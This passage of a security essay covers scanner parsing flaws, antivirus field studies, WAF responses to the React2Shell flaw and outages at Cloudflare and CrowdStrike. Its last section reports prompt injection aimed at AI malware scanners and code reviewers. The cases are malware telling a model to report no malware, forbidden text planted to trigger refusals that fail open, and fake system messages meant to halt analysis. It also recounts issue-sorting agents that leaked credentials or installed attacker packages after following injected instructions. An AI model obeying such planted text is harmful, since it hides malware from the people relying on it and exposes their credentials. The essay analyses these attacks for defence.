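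Jana and Shmatikov cite a finding that up to 68 per cent of Windows programs in circulation depart from their format's specification in some way, so a scanner that blocked them all would be useless. Blocking malformed input is probably more practical for web forms, because a few browsers and libraries produce most of them. The developers of this software can correct mistakes in an update, while old programs and documents stay as they are.

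#### One more parser

Jana and Shmatikov's main objection is that normalization is "no easier than parsing". To remove a damaged file from an archive, a normalizer first has to find the files in it and identify the damaged ones, and it can make the same mistakes as a scanner.

This objection is strong for files, but it applies less to a normalizer that writes a new request. If a form has two boundary markers and the normalizer picks the wrong one, it forwards only what it found, in standard form. The application never receives the script hidden behind the other marker, though a customer's data may be lost.

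The protection works only if the application reads the standard form the same way the firewall does. This fails for repeated parameters. A request that contains `q` three times breaks no rule, so a strict parser leaves it unchanged, and ASP.NET still joins the values after the firewall has checked them separately. Normalization would probably not have stopped the split attacks that Mendes used.

A normalizer also reads hostile input before anything else does, so it adds to p_s, the chance of a takeover in the earlier inequality. HTTP-Normalizer probably adds little compared with an antivirus engine, because it parses only one format and is written in Python, which manages memory automatically. But it uses an existing library to separate a request's headers from its body, and a discrepancy or crash in that library would affect every request. The researchers suggest building its rules into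 existing firewalls, which would avoid a separate component.

#### Letting the target do the parsing

Jana and Shmatikov preferred to avoid having a second parser. They proposed that the application parse the file in a process with few privileges and pass the result to the scanner. The rest of the application would use the result only after the scanner approved it. The scanner and the application then could not interpret the file's structure differently, and an attacker who used a file to take over the parser would gain little.

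A weaker version is for the scanner and the target to use the same library. ClamAV read GZIP files with a library closely related to the gzip program, and two of the tricks that defeated other scanners did not work on ClamAV. One of these tricks split a virus between two compressed streams in the same file, and 20 of the 36 scanners missed it.

Scanning a file after the target has unpacked it also helps. When Jana and Shmatikov extracted a malformed archive on a computer running ClamAV's on-access scanner, the scanner detected the virus in the extracted file. It did not detect a virus in a Word document where they had blanked the name of one group of macros, because the word processor never writes its parsed version of the document to disk.

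All of this would require application makers to separate their parsers from the rest of their code and agree with antivirus vendors on a common way to pass on the results. It also works best when scanner and target are on the same machine. A company that scans mail at a gateway does so partly to avoid depending on software on every employee's computer, and the gateway has to parse each attachment without information about which program will open it.

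## Field evidence on what scanners prevent and what they break

Experiments on parsing discrepancies are designed to find failures, so they provide little evidence of how many ordinary attacks a scanner stops. Records from computers and websites in everyday use provide better evidence, and they also include large outages that scanners caused when nobody was attacking.

### Antivirus on fifty laptops

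*A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections* (Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of antivirus software modelled on a clinical trial. The researchers recruited 50 people on a Montreal university campus and sold each a discounted laptop with Windows 7 and Trend Micro's antivirus product. For four months between October 2011 and April 2012, the participants used the laptops as they normally would. They brought the laptops in once a month so the researchers could look for infections the product had missed.

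Trend Micro's product detected 95 different threats on 19 of the laptops (38 per cent). The researchers found another 18 threats on ten laptops (20 per cent). Sixteen of these were adware or other unwanted software, such as toolbars that redirected web searches. The other two were a piece of suspected malware and a fake antivirus program that shut down everything except the web browser and asked for payment.

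The product therefore caught 95 of 113 known threats, or 84 per cent. Leaving out the adware and unwanted software it missed raises this to 95 of 97, although a few of the 95 were adware too. The true share is lower if there were infections that neither the product nor the researchers detected.

Every laptop had antivirus, so the study had no unprotected group for comparison. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues overstated their findings when they inferred that almost one new machine in two would have become infected within four months without antivirus. With only 50 participants, the share of users who encounter malware could plausibly lie between 26 and 52 per cent. Users might also never have opened some of the detected files, in which case those files would have done nothing.

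Computer experts made up 18 per cent of the participants but 31 per cent of those with at least one detection. The sample is small, but Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues (2018), in *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks*, again linked expertise to malware attacks, along with heavy network use and peer-to-peer file sharing. This may be because experts download and install more software. The results don't support the idea that people who know computers well can do without a scanner.

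### Comparing protected and unprotected computers

Microsoft had a far larger sample from its Malicious Software Removal Tool, which runs on most Windows computers every month, removes selected common malware, and can report whether the computer has working antivirus. *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report, Volume 14* (Alyias, Batchelder and colleagues, 2013) used these reports for the second half of 2012. About 24 per cent of computers had no antivirus running or had an out-of-date product. The tool cleaned malware from 11.6 to 13.6 of every 1,000 of these unprotected computers it scanned, depending on the month, compared with 1.4 to 3.8 of every 1,000 protected ones.

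Microsoft's *Malware Infections 5.5 Times More Likely Without Antivirus Software* (2013) reported that unprotected computers were, on average, 5.5 times as likely to be infected as protected ones, and attributed the difference to the lack of protection. The full report adds that installing antivirus can reduce infections by more than 80 per cent, which follows from the same ratio (1 − 1/5.5 = 0.82). Both claims depend on the assumption that the two groups would have been infected at the same rate if neither had antivirus.

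They probably would not have. Alyias and colleagues mention people who turn antivirus off to run tools for pirating software, and such people also download riskier files. Their risky behaviour is a confounder, a third factor that affects both whether a computer has protection and whether it gets infected. Old software is another likely confounder. Windows 7 computers without the first service pack, a large bundle of updates, were less likely to have antivirus than updated ones, and more likely to be infected even when they had it.

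Cause and effect can also run the other way, because some malware disables antivirus. An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose antivirus prevents nothing at all:

1. Of 100,000 computers, 80,000 have antivirus and 20,000 do not.
2. Malware infects 5 in every 1,000 in both groups, so it infects 400 protected computers and 100 unprotected ones.
3. On 200 of the 400, it turns the antivirus off.
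4. Microsoft's tool then finds 200 infections among 79,800 protected computers (2.5 per 1,000) and 300 among 20,200 unprotected ones (14.9 per 1,000).

The unprotected computers now seem about six times as likely to be infected, even though the antivirus prevented no infections. There is no sign that malware disabled antivirus this often in 2012, but the comparison alone cannot rule it out.

Microsoft's later figures, for the first half of 2014, separate out home computers whose antivirus had expired. According to SC Magazine's *Microsoft report explores dangers of running expired security software*, the infection rate was 0.6 per cent with up-to-date antivirus, 2.2 per cent with an expired product and 2.4 per cent with none. Malware does not usually cause a subscription to expire, and people who forget to renew have not turned off their scanner to run pirated software, yet their computers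 were infected almost as often as those with no antivirus. This suggests that up-to-date antivirus does prevent infections, although people who neglect a subscription may neglect other updates too.

The measured benefit of antivirus also depends on which malware is spreading and who measures it. Unprotected computers were 14 times as likely to be infected in Georgia but only 1.6 times as likely in South Korea, where a fake security program and a Trojan were also infecting protected computers. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues cite a 2009 study by SurfRight, which sold a scanner for checking computers that might already have another. The study found infections on 32 per cent of machines with up-to-date antivirus and 46 per cent of unprotected ones, a ratio of only 1.4. Many of SurfRight's users probably ran its scanner because they already suspected an infection, which would narrow the gap.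 Microsoft's tool may have widened the gap by looking only for common malware, which antivirus vendors also know best.

Updating Windows may matter as much as antivirus. Microsoft (2013) reported that supported versions of Windows encountered malware at similar rates in the first half of 2013, but Windows XP computers were infected six times as often as Windows 8 computers. That comparison is confounded, partly because Windows 8 came with antivirus turned on.

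All these figures are more than ten years old and concern malware that criminals spread widely. They support a high d, the share of otherwise successful attacks that a scanner stops, only for that kind of malware.

### Emergency rules for the React flaw

React is a popular library for building websites, and Next.js is a framework based on it. In late 2025 Lachlan Davidson found that an attacker could use a single web request, without a password, to take over many of the servers running them (CVE-2025-55182). The server rebuilt JavaScript objects from data in the request, and an attacker could craft that data to reach built-in functions and run code.

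Firewall vendors acted quickly:

- **29 November:** Davidson reported the flaw to Meta, where React originated.
- **2 December:** Cloudflare began blocking attacks with a rule whose description did not mention React, as Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2025) shows.
- **3 December:** React and Vercel, the company behind Next.js, disclosed the flaw and released a patch.
- **4 December:** Microsoft published rules that customers of its Azure firewall could add themselves.
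- **6 December:** Vercel's contest for bypasses of its own firewall began.

According to Davidson's site, *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025), a working exploit began to circulate about 30 hours after disclosure. Cloudflare's customers therefore had a rule in place before most attackers had an exploit. F5 says two of its existing general signatures against code injection also blocked an early form of the attack.

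Bypasses followed within days. Vercel offered $50,000 for each new one. *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* (Vercel, 2025) reports that 116 researchers took part and that the company updated its firewall 20 times in 48 hours. Hacktron, one of the winning teams, counts 20 different techniques in *$170k in Bypasses*. One of Davidson's collaborators, quoted by mtlynch in *The React2Shell Story and What Happened Next.js*, counts 23.

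*Playing Cat and Mouse with WAF*, by maple3142 and Ginoah, describes ten bypasses, five of which relied on parsing discrepancies. The other five carried out the attack through a different piece of the server's own code, so rules written for the original version did not match them.

Other vendors had to revise their rules too. Microsoft's *Protect against React RSC CVE-2025-55182 with Azure Web Application Firewall (WAF)* (yuvalpery, 2025) promised updates as new variants appeared and had reached its sixth version by 8 December. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* lists a second rule specifically for bypasses, and Cloudflare announced an improved detection on 10 December in *WAF Release* (2025).

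Vercel says its firewall blocked more than six million attempts against sites still running vulnerable versions of Next.js, including 2.3 million in the busiest 24 hours. This figure is more informative than most counts of blocked attacks, which include those on sites that were never vulnerable. But it doesn't show how many sites the firewall saved, because one attacker can try the same site thousands of times and needs to succeed only once. A firewall that stopped 99.9 per cent of six million attempts would still let 6,000 through.

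Vercel could check how many attacks got past its firewall because it had also changed the software that runs its customers' sites so that the attack would fail there. Malte Ubl of Vercel, who posts as cramforce, wrote that the two layers let the company measure the firewall against this attack, and that the firewall was "very effective". Vercel has an interest in that conclusion, but the method is sound. A second layer that catches what the firewall misses makes it possible to estimate d from real attacks, which can't be done from the firewall's log alone.

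The case supports virtual patching as a way to gain time, but it also suggests that this takes a lot of work. Vercel needed a team on call and more than $1 million in rewards to keep one rule effective against people trying to evade it, while owners who installed the patch needed neither. Cloudflare (2025) announced that its firewall protected all customers, including those on free plans, but still urged them to update React immediately.

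### Outages without an attacker

On 5 December, two days after the React disclosure, Cloudflare's work on the flaw took many of its customers' sites offline. This was one of three large outages caused by a security company's own change. The table draws on the post-mortems *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) and *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (CrowdStrike, 2024), and on Cloudflare's own from 2025. The number of Windows computers and the length of time the update was available come from *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2024).

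| Outage | Change that caused it | Duration | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 2 July 2019 | A new firewall rule | 27 minutes | About 80 per cent of its traffic lost |
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | New detection patterns | Available for 78 minutes; about 99 per cent of machines back after ten days | 8.5 million Windows computers |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | Turning off a tool for testing firewall rules | 25 minutes | 28 per cent of its web traffic |

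#### A rule that took too long to match

The 2019 rule looked for malicious scripts. Its troublesome part amounted to `.*.*=.*`, which means any text, any text again, an equals sign, and any text. Cloudflare's matching program tried the possibilities one at a time, so if a request contained no equals sign, it tried every way of dividing the text between the first two parts before giving up. Starting from the first character alone, it would try 5,151 ways for a text of 100 characters and 501,501 for one of 1,000.

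Cloudflare's web application firewall used up the processors that handled the company's web traffic worldwide when it checked ordinary requests against a trial rule. The rule was not set to block anything, but the firewall still had to run it. Weeks earlier, an engineer had accidentally removed a safeguard against rules that use too much processor time. The outage also locked staff out of some of the tools they needed to fix it.

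Cloudflare's engineers ended the outage by turning the whole firewall off at 14:07, and they turned it back on at 14:52. For those 45 minutes, customers' sites were online without the firewall, so Cloudflare had in effect chosen to fail open. It then planned to move to a pattern-matching engine with a guaranteed limit on running time.

#### A list with 20 entries

CrowdStrike's Falcon monitors companies' computers for suspicious behaviour. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel and compares activity with patterns that CrowdStrike sends out as data files. In February 2024 the company added a new type of pattern with 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

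For months this did no harm, because every pattern accepted anything in the last field and the program never looked up the missing value. On 19 July a new pattern required a particular value there. The program tried to read the twenty-first entry in a list of 20, used whatever it found in memory as an address, and crashed. Because the program ran in the kernel, Windows crashed too. CrowdStrike's checking tool had approved the pattern because the tool was also designed for 21 values.

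ABC News' *Crowdstrike blames update for letting bad data slip through* describes grounded flights, television channels off the air, and disruption at banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this could not repair computers that had already crashed. The faulty component loads early each time Windows starts. The update disabled about 700 times as many computers as CAIDA estimates the Witty worm infected, although Witty also destroyed data.

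The mistake resembles the Symantec and ClamAV flaws, in which a program relied on a wrong number, but in this case the vendor supplied the number. CrowdStrike says the flaw did not let anyone write to memory locations of their choice, so an attacker probably could not have used it to take over a machine.

#### A larger inspection limit

Next.js accepts request bodies of up to 1 MB by default, but Cloudflare's firewall inspected only the first 128 KB. To keep attackers from hiding the React exploit past that point, Cloudflare began raising the limit to 1 MB, one group of servers at a time. An internal tool for testing rules could not handle the larger size, and engineers turned the tool off through a system that updates every server within seconds.

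The older version of Cloudflare's software then looked for the results of the test rules, which no longer existed, and returned an error to visitors. The mistake had been in the code for years. It affected only sites that had turned on Cloudflare's standard firewall rules. The newer version, written in Rust, did not have the mistake.

#### Speed and staged updates

In all three cases the company had a careful process for releasing new software, but the change that caused the outage did not go through it. In 2019 Cloudflare tried new software on its own staff first, then on a few customers, then on everyone. It deliberately let firewall rules skip these stages, because attackers move fast and it was changing its rules about once every three hours. CrowdStrike likewise sent its patterns to all customers at once. It treated them as data, although bad data could crash a computer just as bad code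 could.

The React flaw shows that speed matters, but also that vendors often have hours to spare. A working exploit appeared 30 hours after disclosure, so spending one or two hours on a staged release would have done little harm. For attacks already in progress, Cloudflare kept the option of an immediate worldwide release after 2019.

Releasing one kind of change in stages does not protect against failures caused by other kinds. Cloudflare promised staged releases for rules in 2019, and in 2025 it was raising the inspection limit gradually, but a change to the switch for the test tool caused the outage. A longer outage on 18 November, about two hours and ten minutes according to Cloudflare (2025), had also begun with a security change that reached the whole network.

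Cloudflare now plans to fail open in more cases. If a configuration file is damaged, its software will go back to an earlier version or let traffic through without scoring it. This should prevent some outages but may let more attacks through, and some customers will probably be able to choose whether to fail open or closed. A news site may prefer to stay online, while a bank with an unpatched flaw may prefer to show an error page.

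### O'Callahan's case against third-party antivirus

In January 2017 Robert O'Callahan, who had worked on Firefox at Mozilla, advised people to uninstall every antivirus product except Microsoft's. In *Disable Your Antivirus Software (Except Microsoft's)*, O'Callahan (2017) argued there was "negligible evidence" that the other major products improved security overall. To him, the flaws that Ormandy's team at Google had published suggested that these products made security worse.

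O'Callahan also complained from experience that antivirus products had weakened Firefox by loading code into it at fixed addresses (as Sophos's did with other programs) and had several times blocked its security updates. He wrote that browser developers kept quiet about this because they needed the antivirus companies' help to fix the problems. He conceded only that third-party antivirus might help people with an old version of Windows.

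People who test or promote antivirus products objected. In *Developer claims anti-virus does not improve security*, SE Labs replied that its tests showed some commercial products were consistently stronger than Microsoft's, and that good antivirus added protection even on an updated computer. Cluley, who wrote an early antivirus program, thought a typical user was much more likely to be saved by antivirus than attacked through it. He added in *No, disabling your anti-virus software does not make security sense* that if everybody used Microsoft's product, criminals would have only one scanner to defeat.

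Pilz (2017), a former director of the testing laboratory AV-TEST, came closest to agreeing. *The Living Dead Anti-Virus* accepted that the criticism was true of some vendors but called the advice "terribly wrong". Pilz partly blamed browser makers, who had never agreed on a standard way for antivirus to inspect web content. Microsoft had created an interface in Windows 10 that lets programs send content to the scanner. If browsers used it, antivirus products would no longer have to force their way into the browser, and could become simpler and safer.

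#### What laboratory tests measure

O'Callahan (2017), in *A Followup About AV Test Reports*, examined a test in which Microsoft's product stopped 1,570 of 1,619 attacks (97 per cent), fewer than most of its competitors. He objected that such tests ignore the harm a product does and use malware that vendors have had time to catalogue. In his hypothetical example, a fifth of real attacks use new malware that no product detects, which would lower Microsoft's score to 77.6 per cent and that of the best product, F-Secure's, to 79.9 per cent.

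The gap in percentage points hardly changes, but the ratio of missed attacks falls sharply. In the original test, Microsoft's product missed 49 attacks and F-Secure's missed about two, a ratio of roughly 25 to one. With 405 undetected attacks added to both, the totals are 454 and about 407, so Microsoft's customers would suffer only about 12 per cent more successful attacks. However, O'Callahan guessed both the one-fifth share and the zero detection rate. If some products recognise new malware by its behaviour and others do not, the real difference could be larger.

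#### Which users the evidence favours

The field studies do not settle the dispute, because they compare up-to-date antivirus with no antivirus, and O'Callahan never recommended going without it on Windows. They do weaken the case made by the many readers who replied that they had managed without antivirus for years. Cluley is probably right that most people need a scanner, but his argument does not show that they need a third-party one.

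O'Callahan's advice is reasonable for someone with an up-to-date Windows computer at home. The built-in scanner gives at least part of the benefit seen in Microsoft's data, and the case for replacing it relies on laboratory tests. The evidence for antivirus of any brand is stronger on old versions of Windows. On Windows XP in 2012, Microsoft's tool removed malware from 4.2 of every 1,000 protected computers and 15.6 of every 1,000 unprotected ones. Upgrading to a newer version of Windows would probably have helped at least as much as antivirus.

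His concern about added flaws matters most for an organisation with determined enemies, but his confidence in Microsoft now looks less justified. Four months after he wrote, Ormandy and Silvanovich found the flaw in Defender's script interpreter, and the exploits of 2026 also worked against Defender. An organisation that follows his advice has fewer vendors to trust, but its scanner still has flaws.

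Hospitals and airlines also have to consider outages. An organisation with the same product on every computer can lose all of them to one bad update, as many CrowdStrike customers did in July 2024. CrowdStrike now releases its patterns in stages and lets customers decide when and where to install them. A hospital can try an update on its office computers before installing it on the wards, but the wards then go without the newest patterns for a while.

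## Attacks on AI scanners and code reviewers

Since 2025, researchers have found malicious files containing English text that has no effect when the program runs and makes sense only as a message to a language model inspecting the file. Other attacks have targeted AI systems that review code or sort bug reports. Some of these systems held credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that let a program act on somebody's behalf. Most reports of these attacks come from companies that sell scanning products. These companies see a lot of malware, but they also benefit if customers worry about it.

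### Attempts to get a clean verdict

In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded to VirusTotal a malicious Windows program that its author had named Skynet. According to Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), the program contained a short passage telling any model that read the code to forget its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware.

Check Point, a security vendor, gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both ignored the passage and continued the analysis. The program seemed half finished, since it collected private keys but only printed them on the screen. In an article kept by the AI Incident Database, Check Point's research manager, Eli Smadja, called the malware naive but said he expected attackers' methods to improve.

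In late 2025 Koi, which sells an AI scanner, found a similar message in a package on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. The package imitated the name of a popular programming tool. When a developer installed it, a script sent the attacker the computer's environment variables, which are stored settings that often include passwords and access keys. The message, in one line of the code, assured the reader that the code was legitimate and tested. Nothing else in the program used it.

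Koi does not know whether the sentence fooled any scanner. Koi's own scanner, which looks for attempts to manipulate a model, detected the package because of the sentence. The attacker hardly needed the trick, because npm had left the package online even after a conventional analysis project flagged an earlier version as malicious in February 2024. Vulnerability databases listed only that version. The attacker kept publishing new ones, and downloads approached 17,000.

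Nobody has shown that either message produced a false clean verdict in real use. This is only weak evidence that scanners resist such messages, because a successful one would produce what looks like an ordinary clean result. Controlled tests, such as one by Cloudflare, are a better way to measure how often planted text changes a verdict.

### Attempts to prevent a verdict

Shai-Hulud is a family of malware that has spread through public code registries since September 2025. Its early versions were worms that stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected copies of the developers' own packages. The security vendor Zscaler reports in *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) that the group behind the malware released the worm's full source code in May 2026. So other attackers may have made the later versions.

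In June 2026 some of these packages carried text meant to stop a model from giving any verdict. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes one on npm. (This is David Cohen of JFrog, which sells scanning software, not the Cohen who proved the theorem about virus detection.) The package's main file began with what looked like a request involving classified documents about weapon systems, followed by the malware in scrambled form.

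The passage targeted the model's guardrail, a separate safety layer that checks the model's input and output. If a guardrail detects a forbidden subject such as weapons, it cuts off the model's answer and returns a refusal. This is sensible when a stranger asks a chatbot for help with a weapon, but in a malware scanner it lets a file's author block the scanner's report by mentioning a forbidden subject in the file.

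The other example is Hades, a wave of 37 infected files in 19 packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python code. Its script opened with a long comment. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, reported that the comment was about nuclear and biological weapons, and quoted an analysis that also found fake system instructions in it.

Analysts disagree about the purpose of the comment. The vendor StepSecurity thought it was meant to make a model ignore the scrambled code and declare the package clean. A public record of malicious packages, OSV's *MAL-2026-5324* (2026), describes it as a way to trigger refusals. The comment could do either, and both results would help the attacker.

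#### JFrog's test

JFrog gave the npm file to several models through chatbots, through APIs, in the coding agent Claude Code and on a local computer.

| Setup | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude, in every setup tested | Refused |
| Gemini, through its API | Refused |
| Gemini, as a chatbot | Identified the malware |
| ChatGPT | Identified the malware and the planted text |
| DeepSeek | Identified the malware and the planted text |
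| Qwen, on a local computer | Identified the malware and the planted text |

In the blocked cases, the researchers saw the partial answer mention the scrambled code and the planted text before the guardrail replaced it with a refusal. Together with Gemini's two different results, this suggests that the outcome depended more on the safety layer around the model than on the model's ability to recognise malware.

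The test shows that a model's success in a chat window does not guarantee the same result through the API, which an automated scanner would normally use. It does not show which model makes the best scanner, because it used a single file, Cohen does not report repeated runs, and the results apply to particular settings that vendors can change.

#### How a refusal becomes a pass

A refusal is harmless if the software around the model handles it correctly. Suppose a company has a model check each new package before its developers may install it:

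1. The company's software sends the package to the model and asks for a list of anything suspicious.
2. The guardrail replaces the answer with a sentence declining to help.
3. The software searches that sentence for findings and there are none.
4. It records "nothing found" and releases the package.

This system fails open, probably unintentionally. Its programmers allowed for two results, malicious and clean, and treated anything other than malicious as clean. ClamAV also lets oversized files through by default, but that is a documented setting.

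As a remedy, Zscaler and JFrog's Cohen both recommend treating a missing verdict as a third result and holding the package until another scanner or a person has examined it. None of the reports identifies a company whose scanner released one of these packages after a refusal, so the danger is plausible but its extent is unknown.

Failing closed has a drawback here too, because it can delay harmless packages. Software for biologists may contain terms that set off a guardrail against biological weapons, and according to SC Media, Hades targeted packages used in bioinformatics. An attacker might also delay a harmless project's next release by adding a comment that triggers a refusal. The extra work may still be manageable. If a company checks 2,000 package versions a day and the model refuses five in every thousand (both figures are invented), someone has to review ten a day.

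Conventional rules could have caught the npm package without a model. It was presented as containing only type definitions, which describe data and do not need to run, yet it started a script during installation. Its main file also decoded and ran one enormous scrambled string. The planted text is another warning sign, since legitimate software has little reason to include messages for a scanner.

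#### Text that the target never reads

The model reads the comments in a program, but they have no effect on the target, much like the extra packets in Ptacek and Newsham's insertion attacks. Normalization is an obvious remedy here too. Other software could remove the comments before the model reads the file.

This would have removed the Hades text but not the sentence Koi found, because that sentence was part of the code. Clive Robinson, replying to Schneier's post, pointed out that an attacker could also put messages in variable names or in code that never runs. To remove all such text, a normalizer would have to determine what the program does, and Cohen's 1987 proof shows that no procedure can do this for every program.

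Attackers can also imitate the software around the model. SentinelOne's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses a Mac backdoor that the company, also a vendor, links to North Korea. The file contains 38 fake system messages about expired access, full disks, lack of memory and repeated failures. Their layout imitates how an automated analysis tool might present data to its model, apparently to make the model treat its session as broken and stop.

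SentinelOne does not report testing the messages on a model. But the case shows a limit to the advice to fall back on conventional scanners. Somebody uploaded the file to VirusTotal on 22 May, and a month later the conventional engines there still did not detect it. Apple's built-in scanner detected it, but only by recognising that exact file. If an AI scanner had abandoned its analysis of the backdoor, the VirusTotal engines would not have caught it.

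### Reviewers that hold credentials

Many AI reviewers can do more than return a verdict because of where they run. Software projects often keep their code in a GitHub repository, where strangers can open an issue to report a problem or a pull request to propose a change. Either can start a workflow, a series of programs that GitHub runs automatically. Some workflows publish new versions of the software, so they need credentials. Others now include AI agents, models that can use tools such as a command line.

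#### CodeRabbit

CodeRabbit is a popular service that reviews pull requests with language models. Amiet (2025), in *How We Exploited CodeRabbit*, explains how researchers at the security firm Kudelski took over one of its servers in January 2025. They did not have to trick a model. CodeRabbit also ran dozens of conventional checking tools, including Rubocop, which examines programs written in Ruby:

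1. Amiet created a private project and gave CodeRabbit access to it.
2. Amiet then opened a pull request containing a settings file for Rubocop and a short Ruby program. The settings file named the program as an extension.
3. CodeRabbit ran Rubocop with those settings.
4. Rubocop loaded the extension, which sent the server's environment variables to Amiet.

The variables included a database password, keys for paid AI services and the private key that CodeRabbit used to identify itself to GitHub. Customers had given CodeRabbit permission to change their code, so anyone with the key could have changed it too.

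Amiet puts the number of exposed repositories at one million, a figure from CodeRabbit's website. As Amiet notes, it probably includes projects on other platforms, which the GitHub key would not give access to. The exposure was still large, because more than 80,000 accounts had installed the GitHub version. Amiet tested the key on only a few of those accounts to avoid disrupting the service.

The AI reviewer correctly warned of a critical security risk in a comment on the pull request, but CodeRabbit's own server was running the risky code at the time. As with FireEye's appliance, the service was exposed before anyone could act on the warning.

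CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) says that the company normally ran such tools in a sandbox but had mistakenly left Rubocop outside it. The company turned Rubocop off within an hour of the report, replaced its credentials within three hours and moved Rubocop into the sandbox within twelve. It found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw.

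Amiet doubts that a company can block every way that dozens of changing tools might run untrusted code. It is safer to assume that one of them will, so the tools should run in isolation, without credentials and, where possible, without internet access.

#### Google's issue sorter

In December 2025, Aikido, another vendor of scanning products, published a flaw that attackers could exploit through the model itself. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes a workflow in which Google used its Gemini model to sort issues for Gemini CLI, a command-line tool. The workflow put each issue's title and text into the model's prompt, and the agent had access to several credentials.

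Google had limited the agent to four commands, which let it print text and view, edit or comment on issues. Editing issues is fairly harmless unless the agent also has access to secrets, as this one did. Aikido made a private copy of the project with test credentials and submitted a fake bug report that ended with extra instructions. The agent followed the instructions and added two of the credentials to the issue's text. In the real project, anyone could have read them there.

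The workflow did guard against command injection, the older attack that worked through file names in Barracuda's gateways. It stored the issue's text in environment variables so that the shell would not run any of it as a command. This does not prevent prompt injection, because the model still receives the same text.

Google fixed the flaw within four days. Aikido says the same pattern affects at least five Fortune 500 companies, which it does not name. It had confirmed a working attack in only some of the workflows it found. By default, the equivalent agents from Anthropic and OpenAI run only when someone with permission to change the project triggers them, but developers can turn this restriction off.

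#### Cline

On 21 December 2025, the developers of Cline, an AI programming assistant with about five million installations, added a workflow in which Claude sorted incoming GitHub issues. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), an independent researcher's account, shows that anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the workflow and that Claude could run any command. The workflow inserted the issue's title directly into the prompt.

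Khan tested this on a copy of the project. A title disguised as an error message led Claude to install a package that Khan controlled. During installation, the package ran a program before Claude could inspect it. The attack worked in every attempt.

The sorting workflow itself had few permissions, and it did not hold the credentials for publishing Cline. An attacker could reach them in several more steps:

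1. The attacker's program fills the project's cache with more than 10 gigabytes of junk. The cache is a store of files that GitHub keeps to speed up later workflows, and when it is too full, GitHub deletes the files that workflows have gone longest without using.
2. The program puts altered files in place of the deleted ones.
3. That night, the workflow that publishes test versions of Cline loads the altered files and runs the attacker's code.
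4. The code steals the publishing credentials, which work for ordinary releases as well as test versions.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, received no substantive reply to several follow-up messages, and published it on 9 February. According to an extract from Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the company removed the workflow within 30 minutes. It then began replacing its credentials but deleted the wrong npm token. The page it used to check this showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked.

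On 17 February somebody used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) states that the only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, an unrelated, legitimate program. It remained the current version of Cline's program for about eight hours. Whoever published it could have included malware instead.

It is not certain that this person obtained the token through prompt injection. Khan calls the issue-sorting workflow the most obvious route but says the entry point is unclear from the evidence. The nightly workflows failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way that suggests cache tampering. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) reports that an account opened and closed several test issues on 31 January. Both events are consistent with an attack through the issue-sorting workflow, but neither shows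 what Claude did.

#### Trivy

Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security, checks software for known flaws before release. The March 2026 attack on Trivy is a useful comparison because it did not depend on any error by a language model. Aqua Security gives its own account of the attack in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026).

In late February attackers exploited a misconfigured GitHub workflow in the Trivy project and stole a privileged token. Aqua replaced its credentials after disclosing the incident on 1 March, but did not revoke the old ones all at once. The official advisory, reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), says the replacement took a few days, during which the attackers could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials.

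On 19 March the attackers altered the component that runs Trivy inside other projects' workflows. Those projects usually request it by a version label, which anyone with enough access can point to different code. The attackers redirected 76 of the 77 labels, so projects that had changed nothing began to run the attackers' version.

The first half of the 204-line altered script searched the machine for credentials and sent them to the attackers. The second half ran the normal scan, so users saw the report they expected. The altered component was available for about twelve hours. The attackers also released an infected version of Trivy itself, and Aqua later warned that they were using stolen npm tokens to spread malware.

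A project could have protected itself by requesting the component by its commit hash. Attackers cannot redirect this identifier because it is calculated from the exact code. Using a hash does not help a project that first adopts the component after somebody has altered it. It also delays updates until a developer changes the hash, much as staged releases delay a scanner's new patterns.

#### What a better model would have prevented

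| Case | Model's error | Conventional flaw | Excess privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | None; it warned of the risk | Rubocop ran outside the sandbox | Rubocop could read the key to customers' code |
| Google's issue sorter | Followed instructions in an issue | None needed | The agent could read credentials and publish text |
| Cline | Followed instructions in Khan's tests; unproven in the real attack | Shared cache; exposed token left active | The agent could run any command; test-release credentials also worked for ordinary releases |
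| Trivy | None involved | Badly configured workflow; incomplete replacement of credentials | Scans ran where they could reach other projects' credentials |

A model that never followed planted instructions would have prevented the leak from Google's issue sorter and blocked the attack route that Khan found at Cline. It would have made no difference in the CodeRabbit or Trivy cases. Keeping credentials away from the component that handled untrusted material would have reduced the damage in all four cases.

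This separation has a drawback, because a reviewer without permission to change code cannot repair the mistakes it finds. Some workflow also has to hold the credentials for publishing, but it does not have to read strangers' messages or load files that another workflow could have altered. Khan recommends limiting the issue sorter to reading files and making the few GitHub requests it needs, keeping shared caches out of release workflows, and using separate credentials for test versions.

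A shared reviewer also changes the earlier inequality. A customer deciding whether to install CodeRabbit would count only the loss of its own code in L_s, the loss from a takeover of the scanner, but an attacker would count every customer's code, because one key gave access to all of it. Each new customer therefore makes the service more worth attacking, which raises p_s, the chance of a takeover, for existing customers.

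## Tests of language models as malware scanners

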